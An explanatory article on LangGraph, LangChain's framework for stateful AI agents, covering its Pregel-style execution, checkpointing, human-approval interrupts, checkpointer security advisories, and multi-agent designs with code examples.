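# LangGraph: LangChain's framework for building and running stateful AI agents

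## What is LangGraph, and how does it run an agent?

LangGraph is an open-source library for building AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action until a task is done. LangChain, a company that already published a popular library under its own name, released LangGraph in January 2024. It is available for Python and JavaScript, and the Python version has reached 1.2.24, according to LangChain's package page, *langgraph 1.2.24*. A developer defines an agent as a graph of steps that share a set of data. LangGraph then determines which step is due, runs it and records the result.

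A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up a customer's order or search a company's files. To make this possible, developers give the model descriptions of functions, known as tools. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a request with the function's name and the values to run it with. The surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which may answer or make another tool call. LangChain recommends agents that work this way for unpredictable problems, and contrasts them with workflows, which give the model less freedom.

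The "graph" in LangGraph is the mathematical kind, a set of points joined by lines. Each point, or node, is one step of the agent's work, usually an ordinary function. Each line, or edge, is a rule that determines which node runs next. A path that starts and ends at the same node is a cycle. IBM's *What is LangGraph?* describes cycles as essential for running agents, because the outcome of one step depends on earlier steps in the loop.

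### The loop that came before

LangChain's original ready-made agent, AgentExecutor, ran a two-step loop. First, the model either named actions to take or wrote a final answer. If it named actions, the program carried them out and returned the results to the model. According to LangChain's launch post, *LangGraph* (17 January 2024), the same logic had brought fame to AutoGPT, an early project for agents that ran with little supervision.

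The post uses a failed document search to show why loops are useful. Suppose a program answers questions from a collection of documents. In the simplest design, it searches once and passes the results to the model, which writes the answer. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has no relevant documents to draw on. In a loop, the model can recognise that the results are poor, write a better query and search again.

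AgentExecutor could do this, but it left nearly every decision to the model, and developers putting agents into production wanted to make some of those decisions themselves. LangChain reports that they asked to force an agent to use a particular tool first, to control how it calls tools, and to change the prompt depending on the stage the agent had reached. Some requests were small. For example, one existing setting always sent a tool's output straight to the user, and developers wanted the model to decide case by case whether to do so.

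LangChain already let developers write custom sequences of steps, called chains. But chains were directed acyclic graphs, meaning that no path led back to an earlier step, so developers who wanted a loop had to accept little control over it. LangGraph was meant to provide both loops and detailed control by letting a person decide the loop's structure while the model makes choices inside it. LangChain pitched it narrowly at first, and in April 2024 was still telling JavaScript developers to use its older chain-building language for anything without a cycle.

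### Why not use an existing workflow tool?

A programmer can write an agent as a single function with a `while` loop. *Building LangGraph* (Campos, September 2025) gives LangChain's fullest explanation of why a developer might still need a library. A program cannot save a half-finished function in a form that another machine could pick up days later. Once the developer divides the agent into separate steps, the program can save its progress or wait for a person's approval between them. Independent steps can also run at the same time, and users can see partial output while they wait. Campos concedes that a very short agent with one prompt and no tools may not need LangGraph or any other framework.

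Software that runs programs as a series of steps existed long before language models, and Campos explains why LangChain adopted none of it. LangChain ruled out Apache Airflow, a widely used tool for data-processing jobs, because it handles only acyclic graphs. Temporal was a closer fit. It is a durable execution engine, which records a program's progress so that the program can continue after a crash. Campos objected that such engines could not stream a model's output to the user as it appeared, added delays between steps that chatbot users would notice, and slowed down as the history of completed steps grew.

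LangChain wrote this account some twenty months after the release and included no measurements of Temporal or any other product. The launch post does support the argument against Airflow, since it described most data orchestration frameworks as acyclic. It does not mention durable execution, so it is harder to tell how much those three objections mattered when LangChain made the decision.

Campos calculates that running a LangGraph step takes the same amount of work however many steps came before, because the program only needs the latest saved snapshot. But the snapshot grows with each step if the agent keeps its whole conversation. LangChain's *LangGraph runtime* documents a beta feature that saves only the additions to the conversation.

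Temporal's side has since responded, mostly by offering to work with LangGraph. In *LangGraph in production*, Ruhe, Hyde and Strauch (2026) announced a plugin in July 2026 that runs LangGraph graphs on Temporal. They argue that "checkpoints are not durable execution". A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of the agent's data. If the process running the agent dies, the snapshot survives, but something else has to detect the failure and restart the work. For long histories, they point to a Temporal feature that lets a run continue for weeks without its record growing indefinitely. They give no figures for delays between steps and do not discuss streaming, so those two objections remain unanswered.

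Temporal's *LangGraph integration* says that the plugin requires each node to run either as a separate Temporal task, with its own time limits and retries, or inside the main Temporal program, where its code must be deterministic. LangChain now presents the two products as complementary, and its *Temporal executes your workflows. LangGraph builds your agents* reports that many teams run both. Both companies have products to sell, but they agree that the open-source library does not restart a crashed agent by itself. Campos placed the task queue, which would handle such retries, in LangChain's hosted product rather than in the library.

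### Building a small graph

The document-search agent from the launch post takes about thirty lines of Python. In this version, `model` is a language model that has received a description of the `search` tool.

```python
from typing import Annotated
from typing_extensions import TypedDict
from langgraph.graph import StateGraph, START, END
from langgraph.graph.message import add_messages

class State(TypedDict):
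    messages: Annotated[list, add_messages]

def call_model(state):
    reply = model.invoke(state["messages"])
    return {"messages": [reply]}

def run_tools(state):
    calls = state["messages"][-1].tool_calls
    return {"messages": [search.invoke(c) for c in calls]}

def next_step(state):
    if state["messages"][-1].tool_calls:
        return "tools"
    return END

builder = StateGraph(State)
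builder.add_node("model", call_model)
builder.add_node("tools", run_tools)
builder.add_edge(START, "model")
builder.add_conditional_edges("model", next_step, ["tools", END])
builder.add_edge("tools", "model")
agent = builder.compile()
```

The class `State` declares the state, which is the data that all the nodes share. Here it has one field, the list of messages. LangGraph keeps each field in a channel, a container that holds the current value and a version number. By default, a new value replaces the old one, but the developer can attach a reducer, a function that combines the existing value with the update. The reducer in this example, `add_messages`, adds new messages to the end of the list, but a message with the same identifier as an earlier one replaces it. LangChain recommends `add_messages` over plain list addition because a person reviewing the agent's work may want to correct a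 message, not just add another.

The two nodes are ordinary functions. Each receives the state and returns only the fields it changes. Google's tutorial *ReAct agent from scratch with Gemini 2.5 and LangGraph* uses the same arrangement, with a weather forecast in place of the document search.

The edge from `tools` to `model` is fixed, so search results always go back to the model. The edge out of `model` is conditional. After the model replies, LangGraph calls `next_step`, which checks the latest message and returns `"tools"` if it contains a tool call, or the end marker if it does not. Defining the graph's nodes and edges gives the developer the control that AgentExecutor lacked. To make the agent always search before the model replies, the developer could add a node that searches for the user's exact words and connect the start of the graph to it. The developer could also cap the number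 of searches by counting them in `next_step`.

Two other constructs cover cases that plain edges handle badly. `Send` runs the same node once for each item in a list whose length is unknown until the agent runs. `Command` lets a node both update the state and choose the next node, but it does not cancel the node's fixed edges, so using both can send the agent down both paths.

The last line compiles the graph into a form the runtime can execute. Compilation also checks the structure for problems, such as nodes that no edge leads to, and attaches options such as the component that saves checkpoints. Campos explains that every node gets a hidden control channel that represents all its incoming edges. When the program follows an edge, it writes to the control channel of the node at the other end, which schedules that node to run. A change to `messages` does not by itself cause any node to run.

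### How the graph runs

LangGraph takes its execution method from Pregel, a Google system for large-scale parallel computation on graphs. Work proceeds in rounds called super-steps, and nodes exchange information only between rounds. LangChain first tried to do without a formal algorithm, and Campos recalls that a precursor of LangGraph behaved unpredictably when nodes ran at the same time. Standard algorithms for ordering steps were unsuitable because they assume a graph without cycles.

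Each round goes as follows:

1. The runtime compares the current version of each channel with the version that each subscribed node last saw. Any node whose channel has a newer version is due.
2. It runs all the due nodes in parallel, each with its own copy of the state, so no node can see what the others are changing.
3. When every node has finished, it applies their updates to the channels in a fixed order, using the reducers, and gives the changed channels a new version number.
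4. It returns to the comparison. If no node is due, the run is over.

Suppose an employee asks the agent above how long parental leave lasts, and the first search goes badly. The run might look like this:

| Super-step | Node | Added to `messages` | Due next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `model` | A request to search for "time off" | `tools` |
| 2 | `tools` | Three documents about public holidays | `model` |
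| 3 | `model` | A request to search for "parental leave policy" | `tools` |
| 4 | `tools` | The parental leave policy | `model` |
| 5 | `model` | The answer | None |

After the fifth super-step, `next_step` returns the end marker, so the program doesn't write to any control channel and the next comparison yields nothing to run.

This graph would run indefinitely if the model kept requesting searches, so LangGraph also stops with an error after a set number of super-steps. According to LangChain, the default limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. That is high enough to allow about 5,000 model calls in a graph like this one, where every other super-step calls the model. A lower limit takes one line of configuration and is sensible for anyone worried about cost.

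### When two nodes write to the same field

So far only one node has run at a time. Now suppose the agent searches the staff handbook and the company's email together, and both nodes put their results in a field called `found`:

```python
class State(TypedDict):
    question: str
    found: list

def search_handbook(state):
    return {"found": ["Handbook: 16 weeks"]}

def search_emails(state):
    return {"found": ["Email: now 18 weeks"]}

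builder = StateGraph(State)
builder.add_node("handbook", search_handbook)
builder.add_node("emails", search_emails)
builder.add_edge(START, "handbook")
builder.add_edge(START, "emails")
graph = builder.compile()
graph.invoke({"question": "How long is parental leave?", "found": []})
```

This graph compiles, but running it produces an error, which LangChain's documentation covers under *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*. The field has no reducer, so an update normally replaces the existing value. Here two updates arrive in the same super-step, and LangGraph has no rule for choosing between them. If the nodes had run one after the other, the second result would have overwritten the first without an error.

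The repair is to give the field a reducer (after importing Python's `operator` module):

```python
    found: Annotated[list, operator.add]
```

The operator joins lists, so `found` keeps both results and becomes `["Email: now 18 weeks", "Handbook: 16 weeks"]`. The email comes first even though the code adds the handbook node first, and it would still come first if the email search took ten times as long. Before applying any updates, the runtime sorts the finished tasks by an internal path. For nodes triggered by edges, that path ends in the node's name, so the order is in effect alphabetical. The Chinese-language walkthrough *pregel algo* reproduces the LangGraph source code for this sort.

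An older LangChain guide, *How to create branches for parallel node execution*, warns that updates from parallel nodes may not arrive in a consistent order, and recommends storing each result with a value to sort by. The source code and Campos's account both contradict the warning, and the code is better evidence of what the library does. The recommendation is still sensible, because an order that depends on names is easy to change by accident. For example, renaming `emails` to `mailbox` moves the handbook to the front. That could matter, since a later model call may read the list and respond differently to a different order.

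LangGraph applies updates in a fixed order, so if the nodes return the same values, the resulting state is the same, whichever node finished first. The agent as a whole is still unpredictable, because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Campos wants the fixed order because it makes faults easier to trace. When two runs differ, the developer can look for the cause in the model or the tools rather than in the framework's timing. The guarantee covers only the state that LangGraph manages, so two parallel nodes that both change an outside database can still interfere with each other.

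Running in rounds can slow an agent down and can make a node run more than once. A super-step lasts as long as its slowest node, so a quick branch has to wait for a slow one even when it does not need the slow one's result. A node can run twice when the branches leading to it differ in length. Suppose the email results go through an extra node, `summarise`, before both branches lead to a node called `answer`. With two ordinary edges into it, `answer` runs once in the super-step after the handbook search and again after `summarise` finishes. A developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object ran into this and turned it into a puzzle in *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think*, where one of three small graphs runs its final node twice. A single edge with both sources, `add_edge(["handbook", "summarise"], "answer")`, prevents this by holding `answer` back until both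 have finished.

A super-step also fails as a unit. If the email search raises an exception, LangGraph applies neither node's update, so the handbook result does not reach the state even though that search succeeded. If the agent has a checkpointer, the component that saves its progress, LangGraph keeps the successful result and reruns only the failed search.

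## How does LangGraph save, pause and resume work?

LangGraph saves an agent's progress at the boundaries between super-steps if the developer compiles the graph with a checkpointer. LangChain's *Checkpointers* illustrates this with a graph that runs `node_a` and then `node_b`. The state has a text field, `foo`, where a new value replaces the old one, and a list, `bar`, whose reducer appends new items. Each node writes its own letter to both fields.

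One run of this graph leaves four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | `foo` | `bar` | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the input | Not set | `[]` | The start marker |
| 2. After the input | `""` | `[]` | `node_a` |
| 3. After `node_a` | `"a"` | `["a"]` | `node_b` |
| 4. After `node_b` | `"b"` | `["a", "b"]` | None |

If the process dies while `node_b` is running, a program can call the graph again with no new input and continue from `node_b`, because the third checkpoint holds the results so far and the name of the node that was due. According to Campos, each checkpoint also includes the version numbers that the runtime uses to decide which nodes are due, so a different machine can resume the work months later.

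### Threads and stores

LangGraph groups checkpoints into threads, one for each conversation or task. The calling program passes a thread identifier with each run. If the identifier already exists, LangGraph loads the thread's latest checkpoint, so a chatbot has the earlier messages. The run starts with an empty state if the identifier is new.

LangGraph has a separate kind of storage, called a store, for information that has to outlast a single conversation. A support agent might keep the discussion of one order in a thread and the customer's preferred language in a store, so that it can use that language again in next month's conversation.

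The checkpointer determines where checkpoints are stored. The simplest one keeps them in memory, and LangChain warns that they disappear when the process restarts. LangChain recommends SQLite, a database in a single file, for development and PostgreSQL for production. Its hosted server handles checkpointing itself.

### What a crash can lose

The checkpointer records each node's output as soon as that node finishes, so LangGraph can keep a successful node's result when a parallel node fails. The checkpointer stores these records in a separate table from the full checkpoints, and a developer can later go back only to a full checkpoint.

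How much a crash costs depends on the durability mode, which the developer can set for each run. Take the search agent that needed five super-steps to find a parental leave policy, and suppose its process dies during the fourth:

- In `exit` mode, LangGraph saves only when the run ends, whether in success, in an error or in a pause for outside input. The crash loses all three finished steps, and the agent has to start again from the question.
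- In `async` mode, LangGraph saves each checkpoint while the next step runs. The third checkpoint may not have reached the database, in which case the agent repeats the third step's model call.
- In `sync` mode, LangGraph finishes saving before it starts the next step. The crash loses only the unfinished work of the fourth step.

LangChain says only that `sync` adds "some performance overhead". Model calls often take seconds, so users of many agents probably won't notice the wait for a database write. `exit` suits short runs that are easy to repeat.

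Since version 1.2, a program planning a shutdown can request that a running graph stop after the current super-step and save a checkpoint, according to LangChain's *Durable execution*. The request does not stop a node that is already running, so a stuck node still needs a time limit.

### Replaying and branching

A program can also resume from an older checkpoint, which LangChain calls time travel. In a replay, LangGraph keeps the results from before the checkpoint and runs every later node again. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, the replay makes new model calls and new requests to outside services, and the results may differ from the first run. A replay cannot undo the first run's outside effects, such as sent messages and database writes, so LangChain advises developers to check for these before replaying.

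A developer can branch a run by editing the state at an old checkpoint and continuing from there. LangGraph saves the edit as a new checkpoint and leaves the original history unchanged. This is useful for debugging. For example, the developer can swap in a better search result to see whether the agent would have answered correctly with it.

Edits go through the reducers, so an edit can add to a value instead of replacing it. Suppose a developer takes the third checkpoint in the table above and tries to change `bar` from `["a"]` to `["c"]`. The reducer adds the new item to the old list, giving `["a", "c"]`, and after `node_b` runs the list is `["a", "c", "b"]`. An edit to `foo` would replace the old value.

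### Pausing for a person

An interrupt is a deliberate pause in which the graph saves its state and waits for outside input, often a person's approval. The developer calls a function named `interrupt` inside a node. This node emails a manager about a refund and then waits for an answer:

```python
def ask_manager(state):
    send_email(state["manager"], "A refund needs your approval")
    approved = interrupt({"refund": state["amount"]})
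    return {"approved": approved}
```

The code looks as though it sends one email, but the manager gets two:

1. The node sends the email and calls `interrupt`, which raises a special exception. LangGraph saves the state, passes the refund details to the calling program and stops. No process has to keep running while the manager decides.
2. The manager approves the next day. The program calls the graph again with the same thread identifier and `Command(resume=True)`.
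3. LangGraph restarts `ask_manager` from its first line, which sends the second email.
4. The node reaches `interrupt` again. This time the function returns `True` immediately, and the node finishes.

The node restarts after every interrupt, which LangChain documents as normal behaviour. If the node also repeated its question in a loop until the manager gave a valid answer, each further answer would trigger another email.

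A developer can send the email in a separate node that runs first. LangGraph then saves a checkpoint between the two nodes, and resuming reruns only the second. The developer can also wrap the email in a task, a function whose result LangGraph saves separately, so that the restarted node reads the saved result. Some developers object to the extra structure. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, one team reported duplicate log lines after every resume and called splitting nodes "ceremony forced by the runtime".

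Both repairs still leave a small chance of a duplicate email. The process might die after the email service accepts the message but before LangGraph records that the step finished. On resuming, LangGraph would run the step again and send the manager a second email. Engineers call this at-least-once execution. AWS's own toolkit for durable programs also uses it by default, but AWS recommends at-most-once execution for actions such as charging a payment card. With that setting, a crash at the wrong moment can mean the card is never charged.

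To make sure an email or charge goes through exactly once, the developer needs the outside service to detect repeated requests. LangChain suggests sending an idempotency key, a unique reference, with each request. If the service receives the same key twice, it does not act again.

### What an approval step guarantees

If every path to the refund passes through the approval node, and the graph checks the answer before continuing, a normal run cannot issue the refund until something resumes the thread with an approval. The model can't override this safeguard, because ordinary code enforces it. The safeguard also holds when a run is replayed from before the approval node, because LangGraph triggers the interrupt again instead of reusing the old answer.

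But a replay that starts after the approval node and before the refund node issues the refund again without a new approval. Someone who can edit the thread can also skip the approval, because LangGraph can treat an edit as the output of any chosen node and continue from the node after it. Permission to edit or replay threads is therefore close to permission to approve refunds.

`interrupt` does not check who answered. Any program that can resume the thread can supply `True`, so the application around the graph has to check the person's identity and authority. By default, LangGraph does not check the answer's type either. Python treats any non-empty string as true, so a node that tests `if approved:` would treat the reply `"no"` as approval. Since version 1.2.12, developers can declare the expected type, and LangGraph rejects answers that do not match it. Version 1.2.20 added an optional strict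 mode that rejects out-of-date answers, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

A price or policy may change during a long wait for an answer, so LangChain recommends checking such facts again before acting. If the company records approvals in another system, LangChain advises treating the resume only as a sign that the person has come back, and looking up the decision in that system.

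The graph also cannot detect whether the person read the request. Bobriakov (2026) argues in *LangGraph Interrupt Patterns Beyond the Basics* that when every write to an outside system needs approval, reviewers stop reading the requests within weeks and approve them by habit. This is a consultancy's opinion, offered without data, but it is a good reason to reserve interrupts for actions that are hard to reverse.

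### The cost of saving everything

By default, each checkpoint contains the full value of every field. If a list grows by 2 KB at each of 100 steps, the first checkpoint holds 2 KB of it, the second 4 KB and the last 200 KB. Together, these copies take about 10.1 MB, whereas saving only the additions would take 200 KB. Doubling the run to 200 steps roughly quadruples the space for full copies, to 40.2 MB, but only doubles the space for additions, to 400 KB.

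DeltaChannel, which LangChain introduced in version 1.2, saves only the additions. The developer attaches it to a field in place of an ordinary reducer. To load the field, LangGraph starts from the last full copy and applies the additions made since. It saves full copies at regular intervals to limit how many additions it has to apply. In the example, full copies at steps 50 and 100 would add 300 KB, for a total of 500 KB.

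Runkle (2026), in *Delta Channels*, reported that in LangChain's own test of a simulated coding agent, delta channels cut the storage used over 200 turns from 5.3 GB to 129 MB. The test used a stand-in for the model and kept the checkpoints in memory. It is good evidence that delta channels save space, but weaker evidence for Runkle's statement that loading is practically as fast as before, since a production agent would load from a database.

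With DeltaChannel, LangGraph may need earlier checkpoints as well as the latest one to resume a run. Unless the checkpointer has a faster method, LangGraph makes a separate database request for each checkpoint back to the last full copy. Making full copies less often saves space but increases the number of checkpoints to read. LangChain's pages give different default intervals. Runkle gave it as 1,000, LangChain's guide to the runtime describes a default of no full copies at all, and LangChain's *DeltaChannel* lists 100 updates. *DeltaChannel* is the most likely to be right because it reproduces the function's current definition, but setting the interval explicitly avoids relying on the default.

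DeltaChannel also makes deleting old data riskier. LangChain recommends pruning old checkpoints in long conversations. With ordinary channels, pruning removes only the option of returning to those checkpoints, but with DeltaChannel, a recent checkpoint may depend on additions stored with older ones. A pruning program must keep everything back to the last full copy or write a new full copy first. Copying a thread requires the same care, because the field can load as an empty list with no error if older additions are missing.

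The reducer also has to meet stricter conditions. LangGraph runs it every time the field is loaded, and may combine the additions in larger batches than before. The reducer must produce the same result on every load, however the additions are batched. A reducer that gives each message a random identifier would produce different identifiers each time.

DeltaChannel was still in beta in November 2026, and LangGraph 1.2.24, released on 20 November, fixed a bug in how it handled deleted messages. Versions of LangGraph before 1.2 cannot read DeltaChannel checkpoints, so a team that wants to downgrade must first convert or discard the affected threads. DeltaChannel is hardly worth this trouble for short conversations, since a 20-step run in the example above needs only 420 KB with full checkpoints.

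### Security flaws in the checkpointers

LangGraph loads a checkpoint by rebuilding Python objects from stored data. If the loader accepts any type of object, an attacker who controls the data may be able to make the loader run code. Three of the five flaws disclosed between November 2025 and June 2026 were of this kind. The other two were injection flaws, in which a user's input can change the commands in a database query.

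| Flaw | Type | Exposed applications | Possible effect | First version with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 (November 2025) | Unsafe loading of JSON data | Saved untrusted data with the default settings | Attacker runs code | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 (December 2025) | Injection, SQLite checkpointer | Let users choose which field names to filter checkpoints by | Attacker runs database queries | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
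| CVE-2026-27022 (February 2026) | Injection, Redis checkpointer | Let users control the filter in the same way | Attacker alters database queries | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (March 2026) | Unsafe loading of msgpack, a compact binary format | Stored checkpoints where an attacker could change them | Attacker runs code | `langgraph` 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| CVE-2026-48775 (June 2026) | Unsafe loading of JSON data | Stored checkpoints where an attacker could change them | Attacker runs code | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |

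The November 2025 flaw could be exploited under the broadest conditions. LangChain's advisory, *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (GitHub, 2025), covers applications that save user-supplied data, as chatbots routinely do. LangChain restricted which objects the loader would rebuild from JSON and stopped saving new checkpoints in that format. The June 2026 flaw was in the same JSON loader, which LangChain then restricted further.

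The injection flaws required a less common setup. GitHub's advisory *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025) limits the SQLite flaw to applications that let untrusted users supply the names of filter fields, not just the values. But Porat's *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), research for the security company Check Point, showed that an attacker could combine this flaw with the msgpack flaw to run code on the server. Porat reported both flaws, and the Redis flaw, on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw three weeks later, which stopped the combined attack, and released fixes for the other two in February and March. Porat praised the company's quick response and found that its hosted service, which uses PostgreSQL, was not vulnerable.

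LangChain rated the msgpack flaw as less serious. It wrote in GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) that an attacker would first need write access to the stored checkpoints, and that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's combined attack did not need that access. LangChain's assessment is reasonable for systems that already had the December fix, but it understated the danger to anyone still running an older version of the SQLite package, which developers install and update separately.

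Upgrading does not fully fix the msgpack flaw because the strict mode added by the fix, which rebuilds only approved types, is off by default. As of 14 November 2026, LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026) still warns that the loader accepts any Python type, and tells developers of new applications to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true`. In strict mode, LangGraph takes most of the approved types from the graph's declared state. With checkpointers that do not support this list, LangGraph may skip the check and only log a warning.

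Public vulnerability records are not always reliable about fixes. Lutra Security's copy of the record for CVE-2026-28277 lists no known patch, although LangChain's advisory lists version 1.0.10 as the fix. For CVE-2026-48775, PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, lists the fix as version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint package. Lutra Security's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) also lists `langgraph` versions below 1.2.2 as affected, so updating the checkpoint package to at least 4.1.1 and `langgraph` to at least 1.2.2 satisfies both records. LangChain reported no evidence that anyone had exploited either flaw, but it advised teams to restrict write access to stored checkpoints and to change passwords and keys if they suspect a breach.

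## How are several agents combined, and how much should the graph decide?

Each agent so far has had one model and one short list of tools. A company's support desk might need tools for orders, billing and technical faults, with pages of instructions for each. One agent can hold all of this, but a model with too many tools may choose the wrong one, and it has to process instructions irrelevant to the customer's problem on every call. The developer can instead build a separate agent for each subject. LangChain's *Multi-agent* adds that different teams can then maintain their own agents, and that the agents can work in parallel.

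Something then has to determine which agent works next. In some designs a model makes that choice, and in others the developer's code does.

### A supervisor that delegates

In a supervisor design, one agent deals with the customer and delegates work to specialists. Each specialist is available to the supervisor as a tool:

```python
@tool("orders", description="Look up, change or cancel orders")
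def ask_orders(request: str):
    result = orders_agent.invoke({"messages": [("user", request)]})
    return result["messages"][-1].content
```

The supervisor's model chooses a specialist by making a tool call, and it can call several at once. The agents share very little state. The orders agent receives only the request the supervisor wrote, and by default it starts fresh each time, so the supervisor has to include anything relevant from earlier in the conversation.

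The last line of the code returns only the specialist's final message. LangChain's *Subagents* describes a common failure in which the specialist does the work but leaves the result out of that message, so the supervisor never receives it. The supervisor can also introduce errors when it rewords a correct answer for the customer.

### Peers that hand off to one another

A handoff transfers control from one agent to another. In a swarm, each agent has handoff tools for the other agents, and the active agent's model chooses the next agent by calling one of these tools. The tool returns a `Command` that names the new agent's node and records it in the state as the active agent. That agent then talks to the user directly and stays active until it hands off to another.

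The agents usually share a list of messages, but the developer decides how much of each agent's work goes into it. LangChain recommends passing on only the tool call that requested the handoff and a reply confirming it. Every tool call must have a reply, so without the confirmation the next agent receives a malformed history and may fail. Passing on everything makes the next agent process pages of irrelevant material. If that agent needs some of the background, the developer can put a summary in the confirmation.

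Swarms also become awkward as they grow. Ten agents that can all reach one another need 90 handoff tools, whereas a supervisor needs one tool per specialist. For most uses of handoffs, LangChain recommends a single agent rather than several. That agent can change its instructions and tools as the conversation moves on, for example by offering refunds only after the customer has supplied a warranty number.

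### One request through both designs

Suppose a customer asks the support desk to cancel an order. If nothing goes wrong, the two designs make these model calls:

| Model call | Supervisor | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor passes the request to the orders agent | First agent hands off to the orders agent |
| 2 | Orders agent calls the cancellation tool | Orders agent calls the cancellation tool |
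| 3 | Orders agent reports back to the supervisor | Orders agent tells the customer |
| 4 | Supervisor tells the customer | None |

If the customer then asks to cancel a second order, the supervisor design needs another four calls, for a total of eight. In the swarm, the orders agent is still active and needs only two more, for a total of five. LangChain gives the same counts for a customer who buys coffee twice.

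The supervisor is more efficient than the swarm when a request covers several subjects. In LangChain's example, a request compares three programming languages, and each language has a specialist agent with about 2,000 tokens of documentation. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The supervisor consults all three specialists in parallel and writes the answer, which takes five calls and about 9,000 tokens. Only one agent in a swarm can be active at a time, so the swarm needs at least seven calls and 14,000 tokens.

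LangChain also gives figures for a single agent that loads specialist instructions when it needs them. This agent matches the swarm on the coffee orders and needs only three calls for the comparison, but it processes about 15,000 tokens there because all the documentation stays in its conversation. LangChain says the supervisor design processes 67% fewer tokens, but its own totals give 40%. All these figures come from worked examples rather than measurements, and a model that chose the wrong specialist would add calls to any of the designs.

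### Subgraphs

A subgraph is a complete graph used as a node in another graph. Developers often build the agents in a swarm this way, but the parent graph's edges can also determine when a subgraph runs, without a model choosing it. For example, a support desk could place a fraud-checking agent before the refund agent so that no model could skip the check.

The parent and the subgraph share any field that has the same name in both, such as `messages`, and the subgraph's other fields stay private. If they have no fields in common, the developer writes a function that converts the parent's state into the subgraph's input and converts the result back. Separate fields let each agent keep a private message history.

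By default, a subgraph keeps no state between calls, so a billing agent would not have the customer's previous question. The developer can make the state persist within a thread by compiling the subgraph with `checkpointer=True`. LangChain's *Subgraphs* documents that if a supervisor then calls the same billing agent twice at once, both calls save their checkpoints in the same place and conflict. The developer has to prevent such parallel calls. The default mode avoids this conflict because each call has its own place to save.

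### Workers created at run time

`Send` is for work whose quantity is unknown until the agent runs. Suppose a customer complains about several late deliveries in one message. One node extracts the order numbers, and a function then starts a worker for each:

```python
def assign(state):
    return [Send("check_order", {"order": n}) for n in state["orders"]]

builder.add_conditional_edges("list_orders", assign, ["check_order"])
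```

Here the developer's code chooses the next node, and the data determines how many copies of it run. The node can be a simple function or an agent. Each worker receives only the input in its own `Send`, so it can check its order without the rest of the conversation. The workers then write their results to the shared state.

As with any parallel nodes, the field that collects the results needs a reducer, and one slow or failed check holds up the whole batch. Cost can also become excessive, since a message listing 200 orders starts 200 workers unless the developer caps the list.

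### LangChain's 2025 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, written for LangChain, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) compared a single agent, a swarm and a supervisor. All three used OpenAI's gpt-4o and attempted the same 100 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Fu-Hinthorn then added up to six subjects unrelated to the retail tasks, including pharmacy, car repair and Spotify playlists, each with 19 tools and its own instructions. The single agent was given all the extra tools and instructions, while the swarm and supervisor could leave them to specialist agents that the retail tasks did not need.

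The single agent scored slightly higher than the other designs with one unrelated subject, but its score fell sharply with two or more. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout. The single agent used more tokens with each added subject. Token use stayed flat for the other two, and the supervisor consistently used more than the swarm. Fu-Hinthorn charted the scores but described them without numbers in the text, which still has the placeholder "XYZ" in place of the scoring method's name.

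The supervisor had performed much worse at first, mainly because it garbled messages between the specialists and the customer. Fu-Hinthorn removed the supervisor's routing messages from the specialists' histories, gave the supervisor a tool for forwarding an answer word for word, and tested different names for the handoff tools. LangChain reports that these changes improved the supervisor's performance by nearly 50%. The supervisor and the swarm then performed almost equally well, so how the agents passed messages mattered more than the choice between the two designs.

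The benchmark is better evidence about the effect of irrelevant tools than about how well agents work together. Every task needed only one specialist, and Fu-Hinthorn left tasks that need several to future work. The benchmark also did not test one agent with only the retail tools, which might have avoided the problem without extra agents. Models have also improved so much since gpt-4o came out in 2024 that the drop at two unrelated subjects should count as a result about the models of that time.

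Organisations with less stake in LangGraph recommend starting with one agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, which publishes a framework for testing AI systems, warns in *Multi Agent* that designs with several agents often do no better than a simple one. It advises developers to measure a single agent first and improve its tools and prompts before adding others. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives similar advice, saying that splitting work among agents too early creates more prompts to maintain and more places that need approval.

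### The dispute over fixed graphs

After choosing between one agent and several, a developer still has to decide how much of the route to fix in advance. Much of the case for simpler code comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which reported that the most successful teams Anthropic had worked with used simple patterns instead of complex frameworks. It recommended that developers start by calling a model directly, since many patterns take only a few lines of code. It also argued that frameworks can hide the prompts and replies developers need for debugging, and can make it tempting to add unnecessary complexity.

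Anthropic objected to frameworks but recommended fixed paths for well-defined tasks. It reserved model-directed agents for problems whose steps can't be predicted.

In *A practical guide to building agents* (2025), OpenAI briefly criticised graph frameworks that require developers to define every branch, loop and condition in advance. It argued that this becomes cumbersome as the work grows more complex, and that its own Agents SDK was more flexible because developers could use ordinary programming instead.

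LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase replied that April in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025). He accused OpenAI of conflating separate questions, including whether the developer or the model chooses the path, and whether the developer declares the program's structure or writes it as ordinary code. LangGraph developers declare the nodes and edges but fill them with ordinary code, and the path can change on every run. Chase also argued that the Agents SDK was no closer to ordinary programming, because it wraps the agent loop in a ready-made class that makes it hard to see what the model receives. Anthropic had made a similar complaint about frameworks in general.

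Chase was right that a graph need not dictate the route. The two-node search agent is a graph, yet its model determines how many searches to run. OpenAI had a point about effort, because a LangGraph developer must define every node and every permitted route before the run starts. No count supports Chase's statement that the Agents SDK could do only 10% of what LangGraph can do, and both companies were promoting their own frameworks.

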